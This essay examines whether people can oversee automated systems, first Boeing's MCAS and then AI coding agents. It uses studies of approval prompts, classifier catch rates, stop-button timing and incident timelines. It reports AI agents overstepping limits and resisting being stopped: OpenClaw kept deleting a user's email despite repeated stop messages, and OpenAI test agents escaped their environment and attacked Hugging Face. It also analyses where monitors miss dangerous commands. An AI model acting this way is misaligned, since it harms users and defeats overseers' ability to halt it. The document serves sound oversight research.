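| Activations | Could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | Acts once, and again only after the angle of attack has returned to a low value | The pilot does not have to correct the same movement repeatedly |
| Authority | Moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, wherever it already was | Stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column | A late response no longer means losing control |

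Comparing the sensors prevents most false activations. If one happens anyway, limiting MCAS to a single activation stops the error from growing, and limiting its authority ensures the pilot can still fly the aircraft with the control column. The limit on authority also gives the pilot so much more time that responding in fifteen seconds rather than four should no longer decide the outcome.

The new software disables MCAS when the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. The sensors differed by far more than that on both accident flights, so the comparison would have caught both failures. With only two sensors, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so the aircraft loses MCAS for the rest of the flight. For this function that is usually the safer error, because pilots can fly without MCAS in normal conditions.

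A second sensor helps less if the same cause can affect both. Assume, purely for illustration, that each sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵. If the failures were independent, the chance of both occurring in the same hour would be

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

But if 1 percent of the failures have a cause that affects both sensors alike, such as ice or the same maintenance error, the chance of two false readings is about

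0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The shared cause makes the double failure a thousand times more likely. Its rate would then be a hundred times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure, which is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Even with two sensors, the single activation and the limited authority matter because they still protect the aircraft when the comparison fails.

The safety case for the redesigned MAX still relies on the pilots. A false angle-of-attack reading can still shake the captain's column and distort the airspeed reading, and the crew has to deal with both. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, proposed more training, and made the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors work on every MAX. Pilots also still have to fly the aircraft after an unwanted MCAS activation, but the FAA wanted this to need only basic flying skills. Pilots practise those skills on every flight, so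 this assumption is easier to defend than the assumption that they will recognise a hidden fault in four seconds.

### The cost of allowing more time

Manufacturers can reasonably object that long allowances make designs more expensive. If a manufacturer must allow the crew 16 seconds to respond instead of 4, many systems may need a second sensor, a slower actuator or an automatic shutdown, each of which adds parts to buy, test and maintain. Changing an older aircraft can also mean retraining its pilots. Boeing obtained 11 exceptions from newer design rules to keep the MAX similar to the previous 737, according to staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

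The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing and testing the changes to MCAS, and airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. Much of this work and delay came from making the changes after the crashes. The earlier tanker version of MCAS shows that Boeing knew how to build a less demanding system before it certified the MAX. This doesn't prove that a long allowance is always inexpensive, but it weakens the cost argument against one in this case.

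The objection about automation is more serious. If people are too slow, designers tend to give the task to software, which can also fail. MCAS was itself automation that Boeing had added to improve the aircraft's handling. During the review, Boeing and the FAA found another very unlikely failure, in the flight control computers, that would have required a pilot to step in promptly. Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts down false stabilizer commands from the computers. The monitor is also software, so someone has to show that it works and does not shut down the trim when the pilots need it.

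But designers can sometimes give people more time to respond without adding automation. The limits on MCAS, for example, reduced what the software could do. Designers can also slow a failure or make it reversible, and a delay or an undo function may do this for an AI agent. None of these measures relies on another system to diagnose the problem, and they usually have fewer ways to fail.

Where automation has to take over, an assessor can compare the consequences of its failure with those of a late human response. If a monitor wrongly switches off MCAS, the pilots still have an aircraft they can fly and an alert that the function is gone. A pilot who responded late to the original MCAS could be left with a control column too heavy to move. Automation is the safer choice here, but it might not be if an automatic shutdown removes something the crew needs at once, such as engine power just after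 take-off. The designers may then do better to warn the pilots and let them decide, provided they have shown that the crew has time to do so.

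## Testing whether approval prompts stop dangerous agent actions

Unlike the MCAS crews, a user facing an approval prompt can take as long as necessary to respond. The doubtful assumption here is that users will recognise a dangerous action.

An approval prompt is easier to test than a cockpit procedure. Testers need a dangerous proposal, a user who does not expect it and a record of the answer. The main result is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or automatic, refuses. Testers also need to measure the share of safe actions refused, because a reviewer that refused everything would have a perfect catch rate but would leave the agent unable to do any work.

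### What developers have said prompts achieve

Anthropic has described approval prompts as a protection. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* called asking before every file edit and command "a safe default". Elsewhere Anthropic wrote that this default "keeps users safe", but warned of approval fatigue in the next sentences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents deployed agents, lists these prompts among Claude Code's safety features.

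*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human check in Bedrock Agents, the Amazon Web Services product for creating agents. With user confirmation, a person approves a proposed action. With return of control, the person can change the details of the action or add information before it runs. Return of control may hold attention better than a yes-or-no prompt, because a person who has to supply information cannot answer by reflex.

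Like Boeing's assumption about pilots, these descriptions assume that people will respond as intended. None includes a measurement of how often people catch dangerous actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites responses in which Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

### The study of 1,053 testers

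Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a measurement of whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, an AI model that checks a proposed action and allows or blocks it.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands the classifier blocked.

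| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89.0% |

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

In some respects this is a better test than those behind the four-second assumption. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody had learned from an earlier one to expect it. Everyone who approved the command counted as a failure, so the worst results were not hidden in an average. The sample was also large enough that chance would move the testers' catch rate by only about two percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap.

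The drop from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failures, because testers already missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session. Some may not have read the prompt, some may not have understood the command, and some may have understood it but approved it because the computer was not theirs. The published results do not separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. For example, showing fewer prompts might help people who have stopped reading them, but not people who cannot tell what a command does.

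The drop may also overstate the effect of fatigue. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that had seen 50 or more may have included more careless testers from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

### What the person adds to the classifier

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

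| | Classifier refused | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either reviewer stops the command, the two together catch

137 + 800 + 6 = 943

or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If their misses were independent, the combined catch rate would be

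1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) ≈ 0.905

or about 90.5 percent. In that case testers would have caught about 16 of the commands that the classifier missed, instead of 6.

The testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed, so people were also less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed. This comparison is uncertain because Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, a single command that the classifier always allowed could account for many of its misses.

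The testers' low catch rate matters more than the overlap between their misses and the classifier's. Even if the misses had been independent, the testers would have added only 1.5 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate. A person who caught 60 percent of dangerous commands independently of the classifier would raise the combined catch rate to about 95.6 percent.

The table applies the study's catch rates to an invented example in which an agent proposes 100 commands a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous.

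| Reviewer | Average time between dangerous commands that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
| Person | 12 days |
| Classifier | 91 days |
| Both | 96 days |

Under these assumptions, the person delays the average failure by less than two days, and the classifier delays it by almost three months. Neither delay is enough if one dangerous command could destroy something that nobody can restore.

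### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the post announcing auto mode as the new default. The company decided what to measure and how much to publish, though this does not make the counts wrong. It has not explained how the dangerous commands were chosen, so readers cannot tell whether the sample over-represents the kinds of danger that the classifier was built to block.

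The testers also differed from real users. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, which probably lowered their catch rate. Knowing they were being evaluated may have raised it. A programmer working on familiar code might notice that a command does not belong there, but the study cannot show how often.

The classifier may have had an easier task than it has in real use. A clearly dangerous command inserted into a session may have little to do with what the user requested, which would make it easier for the classifier to catch. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 actions in which a real agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it caught 83 percent of them. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 91 percent. That range includes the later 89 percent, although Anthropic has since changed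 the classifier.

The August post doesn't report how often either reviewer wrongly refused safe commands. In the earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. Safe actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low error rate can produce many wrong blocks. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 100,000 actions the classifier would correctly block 89 and wrongly block about 400, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. The catch rate alone would not reveal these mistakes, though users may tolerate them because a blocked agent can usually try another approach.

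Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a database that serves real customers, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the classifier, but less strongly than the experiment does. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages would also mislead if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

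### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

Users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93 percent Anthropic reported earlier. The company suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the approval rate does not prove it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts if one in 1,000 concerned a dangerous action. Researchers can distinguish careless users from those whose agents rarely propose anything harmful by planting a dangerous command and recording whether users approve it.

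Anthropic contrasts the 3 percent of prompts that Claude Code users reject with the 39 percent of plans they reject. Users are evidently willing to disagree with Claude Code in some cases. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if nothing in it is dangerous, and a prompt for a single command usually leaves less to disagree about.

The settings that users choose are better evidence that they do not want to review every action. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. If users would refuse 13.6 percent of dangerous commands when asked, but a quarter of sessions never ask, the catch rate across all sessions is about

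0.75 × 13.6 = 10.2 percent

This assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session. An assessor who claims that the prompt gives protection should count the sessions in which no prompt appears.

### From phone permissions to agent prompts

Security researchers had found similar behaviour long before AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. Other researchers found that people's responses to browser warnings depended on how the warnings looked, and that people paid less attention when they saw the same warnings again.

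These studies make the results for agents less surprising, but a phone permission request is easier to judge because it usually concerns a fixed resource, such as the camera or the contact list. An agent chooses its commands as it works, so the user has to judge both what a command will do and whether the task needs it.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim them, and 20.6 percent that they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

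About 77 percent also said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is the survey's best evidence for keeping some prompts, since people may still read the ones that look dangerous. But these answers are self-reported, and in Anthropic's study most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Sixty-four percent of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure for individual types ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

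Developers who reviewed code closely were not clearly more careful with approval prompts. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing the finished code does not replace reviewing the action, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

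Knowing about the risks did not appear to help either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. This weakens the objection that Anthropic's testers were careless only because they had nothing at stake.

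Both surveys rely on what respondents remember and choose to admit, and neither sample represents all developers, so the surveys can't measure how often developers catch dangerous actions at approval prompts. But in both, developers working on their own projects report the same habits that Anthropic inferred from its usage data.

### A study in which people refused most unwanted actions

People did much better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through 18 everyday actions involving email, travel and purchases. The assigned task required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond it. For example, the agent might offer to read private messages or buy a pass to an airport lounge.

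One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions automatically, and the group approved or refused the other 10, which included all 7 unwanted ones. The third group chose in advance whether to always allow, be asked about or never allow each of four kinds of action.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unwanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| User approves each action | 18 | 59.6% |
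| Model selects which actions to ask about | 10 | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group that approved each action stopped more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did, and still allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required. Participants saw each action described in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, while a programmer's prompt typically shows a command. The session was also short, and 7 of the 18 actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

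The comparison is loose because Yan's unwanted actions were milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands. Some participants may have understood an action and wanted it. In the group asked to approve each action, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group stopped about 68 percent of the unwanted actions, but a third of the participants let the agent read private messages.

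This study is the best reason to doubt that 13.6 percent is a fixed limit of human review. A clearer prompt may raise the catch rate considerably. To test this, researchers would need to show programmers the same dangerous commands with and without a plain description of the consequences, both after they have answered a few prompts and after they have answered a few dozen.

Setting rules in advance did not solve the problem. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions at the moment of action, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. This rate is not cleanly comparable with those of the other groups, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment.

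### When the command hides its effect

If an approval prompt shows only the command, a user may be unable to tell that it is dangerous, however long or carefully they read it. For example, the same command to rebuild a program may delete only temporary files in one project but erase the source code in another, because it runs instructions stored elsewhere in the project.

The same problem affects classifiers that judge the text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic approvers on 682 programming tasks that could cause harm. Claude Code's auto mode reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm by about a quarter, from 19.7 percent with no approval step to 14.8 percent.

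This result is much weaker than an 89 percent catch rate might suggest. It does not directly contradict Anthropic's figure, because the researchers counted harmed tasks instead of blocked commands, and used a different company's model as the classifier inside auto mode and another as the agent. Still, the independent result is a reason not to expect an 89 percent catch rate when the danger is outside the text of the command.

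In a second set of tests, each of 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked 3.9 percent of the harmless twins, and 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. A stricter text-based approver that the researchers built stopped more of the harm but also blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins.

They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the approver a short list of what had changed. With this list, only 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 1 percent of the harmless twins. The researchers were testing their own system. It cannot undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a message already sent. No people took part as reviewers, but a list of files that a command would delete should help a human reader too, because it provides a cue that is missing from the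 command.

In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without close review. This is some evidence that diffs make people more careful, but more careful people may also be more likely to read diffs.

### Whether fewer prompts would help

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if a user's attention runs out, a system that asks about everything may protect them less than one that asks selectively. It places the safest rate of prompting below asking every time. The following example combines invented prompt counts with the catch rates from Anthropic's study.

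Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a session and 10 are dangerous. If it asks about all of them and the user's catch rate has fallen to 5 percent, the user stops

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

dangerous actions on average. If a filter selects only 20 actions for review, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the user's catch rate stays at 17 percent, the user stops

8 × 0.17 = 1.4

The user stops more dangerous actions, even though two of the ten never reach a prompt. But most of the ten still run, and a filter that can pick out the other eight could have blocked them itself. The prompt is then mainly useful for letting the user approve safe actions that the filter selected by mistake.

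In Yan's study, reducing the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not visibly improve people's decisions. But neither number is large enough to cause much fatigue, so the result is weak evidence of how a programmer responds to the hundredth prompt.

Better timing of approval prompts is another option. Salerno and colleagues' *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to checking everything at the end. An early check can stop one mistake from spoiling all later work, but this preference does not show that people catch more errors when they check intermediate steps.

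### The case for keeping prompts

The classifier has to infer what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked an agent to tidy a set of code changes had not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Asking the user is the obvious way to find out, because the user knows what he or she meant.

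An agent and a classifier may also miss the same problems, particularly if one company trained both. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that they cannot sway it toward a bad decision. A human reviewer still knows things that neither model does, such as which database a colleague is using that afternoon.

Some of auto mode's enthusiastic users keep manual approval for part of their work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes its use at three companies. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks each action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. A programmer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews an agent's comments on other people's code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Because Anthropic published these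 accounts to promote the product, the reports of users keeping manual approval are more credible than the praise.

These arguments support asking the user about actions whose consequences are serious or whose purpose only the user knows, but they give much less support to a prompt before every command. The user's knowledge helps only if the user reads the prompt, and the 6 extra catches in Anthropic's study suggest that the testers rarely used such knowledge. However, they had little of it because the projects were not theirs.

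### The case for replacing them

The main argument for the classifier is that it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did and did not get worse as sessions grew longer. Even if the true human catch rate were twice what the study measured, it would be 27 percent, still far below the classifier's 89 percent.

Without a classifier, engineers may also end up with no check at all. Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks entirely. For those engineers, a classifier can improve safety even if it is less reliable than a person who reads each prompt carefully.

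Replacing prompts also saves time. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more sets of code changes, although the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it. People could, but won't necessarily, spend the saved time reviewing plans and results, where they seem more willing to object.

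On this evidence, Anthropic had good reason to stop relying on a prompt before each routine command. The evidence for trusting the classifier alone is weaker. It still misses dangerous commands often enough to matter, and the independent tests suggest that it misses more of them when their text looks harmless. Restricting what the agent can reach, or keeping backups, protects the user even when both the user and the classifier miss a dangerous command.

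Anthropic still keeps a person involved in some cases. It began making auto mode the default on 14 August 2026, and according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November. A configuration for organisations covered by HIPAA, the US law on health information, still started with manual approval. A session in auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. If nobody is present to answer, the agent stops instead.

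When the agent has repeatedly tried something that the classifier flags as dangerous, the system returns to manual approval and the user decides. Such a prompt is unusual, which should help it attract attention. But in Yan's study, people approved 46 percent of the unwanted actions that a model had passed to them. Those prompts described each action neutrally. A prompt that explains why the classifier blocked the action might work better.

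Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The 13.6 percent catch rate does not necessarily contradict this advice, because the study measured whether people noticed one dangerous command among routine prompts. An engineer who knows that the next few commands could take down a live service is doing a different task and may well do it better, though Anthropic gives no catch rate for that kind of review.

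### Testing the people who will answer the prompts

An organisation can measure how often its own staff catch wrong proposals instead of relying on the rates for Anthropic's testers or Yan's volunteers. It can occasionally show staff a proposal that is wrong but harmless, and block the action before it has any effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of test, along with records of how long reviewers take to answer and how often they refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar check and suggests that an organisation could respond to missed errors with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining.

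A test with only 20 reviewers can reveal a large problem. If each saw one planted proposal, about 3 would refuse it at the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and about 12 at the rate of Yan's best group. The organisation should place some of these proposals late in long sessions, when attention is likely to be lowest, and also record how often reviewers refuse ordinary safe actions. If it plants proposals so often that reviewers start looking for them, it will measure how well people perform when they expect a test. That expectation may make reviewers more careful, but the organisation could then claim the higher catch rate only while it kept planting proposals.

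## Judging whether a person can stop an agent that is already running

Once a user turns approval prompts off, or a classifier answers most of them, the agent keeps working while the person watches, so the time the person has to react matters again. An assessor who writes that "a person can stop it at any time" is claiming that the person will notice a problem and also react quickly enough, as Boeing claimed about its pilots.

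Lawmakers often ask for a stop button. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to have one or a similar procedure. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that someone must also have the authority to press the button and the evidence to justify doing so.

### The conditions for a successful stop

For a person to prevent harm by stopping a running agent, five things have to be true:

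1. The person is watching, or an alarm gets their attention.
2. The harmful step is visible.
3. Its meaning is clear enough for the person to see that it is harmful.
4. The stop control works at once.
5. The harm is not yet done when the agent stops.

If each of the five conditions held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The 90 percent figure is invented for illustration, but an assessor should check each condition separately, because testing the stop button covers only the fourth.

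### How far an agent gets in 45 seconds

Suppose that an agent takes 30 actions a minute and that the person watching needs 45 seconds to notice a harmful action, understand it and stop the agent. In that time the agent completes

30 × (45 ÷ 60) = 22.5

or about 22 more actions. The number grows quickly if the person is doing something else:

| Time until the agent stops | Further actions at 30 a minute |
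|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 |
| 45 seconds | 22 |
| 3 minutes | 90 |
| 20 minutes | 600 |

Thirty actions a minute is plausible for a busy stretch of work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with programming agents. The agents made about 2 million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or editing a file) in response to 229,000 requests, or about nine per request. The median Claude Code turn, from a request to the agent's next stop, lasted about 20 seconds. Nine actions in 20 seconds would be 27 a minute, although long turns probably make the true average lower.

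Whether 22 more actions matter depends on the harm. An agent that is wrongly deleting 300 files one at a time takes ten minutes to delete them all, so a person who stops it after 45 seconds saves more than 270.

But if the first harmful action is irreversible, such as sending a confidential file to a customer, the time available is zero. The action appears on the screen as it takes effect, so the person can only begin to recognise the harm once it is done:

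time margin = 0 − 45 = −45 seconds

Even a person who needed only 10 seconds to stop the agent would do so after the file had been sent. Stopping the agent then might prevent its next mistake, but it would not get the file back.

Irreversible actions appear to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged 0.8 percent of them irreversible. At that rate, the chance that 22 further actions include at least one is

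1 − 0.992²² ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. This is a rough guide. An AI model made the classification, most irreversible actions do no harm, and an agent that has gone wrong may take more of them than usual. A count of actions can also make the damage look small, because a single command may delete thousands of files.

### Four messages that did not stop an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she said so, but it began deleting email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of the messages she sent to stop it:

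| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | Asks what is going on |
| 6:01 pm | Tells the agent not to do that |
| 6:02 pm | Tells it to stop |
| 6:03 pm | Tells it to stop again, in capitals |

The agent kept running commands. Between two and four minutes passed from the first message to the last, a range given because the messages show only the minute. Yue then had to run to the computer hosting the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails.

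Yue saw the deletions as they happened and understood what they meant. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, because all she could do there was send it another message. Her original instruction, also a message, had already failed. She believed the agent had lost it while condensing a long history to make room for more text.

The evidence is one case, reported by the person it happened to, but it is enough to show that an instruction to an agent is a poor emergency stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends building stop controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system, so that stopping the agent does not depend on it reading, remembering or obeying a command.

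An assessor can test the stop control by pressing it while the agent is busy and measuring the time until the last action finishes. The test should include any subagents the agent has started, since Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave work running elsewhere. The agent passed at least one task to a subagent in 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions studied by Baumann and colleagues.

### How people supervise agents in practice

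Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40 percent, and interruptions had risen from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.

The data collected by Baumann and colleagues offer an independent comparison:

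| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues (Claude Code only) |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Claude Code users in general | Open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupted | About 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced users) | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote |

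In both sources, people interrupt agents, but in fewer than one turn in ten. The developers Baumann studied are early adopters and may not be typical. Anthropic collected its data before it made auto mode the default, so the users it studied had chosen to give up manual approval. People who now start in auto mode by default may watch less closely.

Someone who needs 45 seconds to stop the agent would be too late for at least half of the turns in either data set. The developers in Baumann's study corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46 percent of requests, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. Correcting the work afterwards is often soon enough for program code, because the developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it, but it is too late for an email that has already been sent.

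The longest turns have the opposite problem, because few people will watch every action. An agent working at 30 actions a minute would take 1,650 actions in 55 minutes. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but they may have meant that they glanced at it occasionally. Of the 12 people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked, and another did something else and came back to inspect the result.

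People also interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic did not list preventing harm among the common reasons. A high interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous action.

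### Mistakes that look like success

A person can read every line of an agent's output and still miss a mistake if nothing looks wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

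Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39 percent. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 tasks with a hidden defect when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

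Beginners in the programming language resolved 17 percent of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers resolved 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, which is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's experienced users are better at spotting trouble just because they have completed more sessions.

The participants checked finished code rather than trying to stop a running agent, and many dangerous actions are easier to see than a subtle defect. But the participants also had far more time than someone watching an agent live. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. An agent working at 30 actions a minute would take more than 300 actions in 10.8 minutes.

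### Why people hesitate to press stop

People may not use a working control even when the danger is plain. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. Trained people hesitate too. Perez reports that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although their procedures require them to do so and try again.

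One reason is the disruption that stopping causes. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops when these are disruptive and restarting is slow. It recommends a separate control that interrupts the system briefly and lets it resume easily. For an AI agent, this could be a pause button that preserves the work so far. If a false alarm wastes ten seconds instead of an hour's work, the person watching can reasonably press the button while still unsure.

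Perez also had two language models classify reported incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but nobody did, what was missing was mostly technical capacity, while for economic and social harms it was mostly legal authority. Stops probably fail less often than the 80 percent figure suggests, because an agent stopped in time may never cause a reportable incident.

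### How long organisations took to notice

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was approving or watching each action. The delays below are therefore how long an organisation took to detect a problem, not how long one operator took to react, and can't be compared with Boeing's four seconds. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

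| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unintended message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test and advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have compromised an internal system and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
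| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

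OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents. Hugging Face had stopped the attack a week before that. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face stopped it two days after detecting it.

The alert of 27 June is more troubling than the nine days. OpenAI's staff found its source and could have stopped the test, but judged this unnecessary. They resemble a pilot who hears an alarm but misreads the fault, except that 23 more days passed before OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that the people responsible for detecting incidents did not know in early July how significant the agents' message board was.

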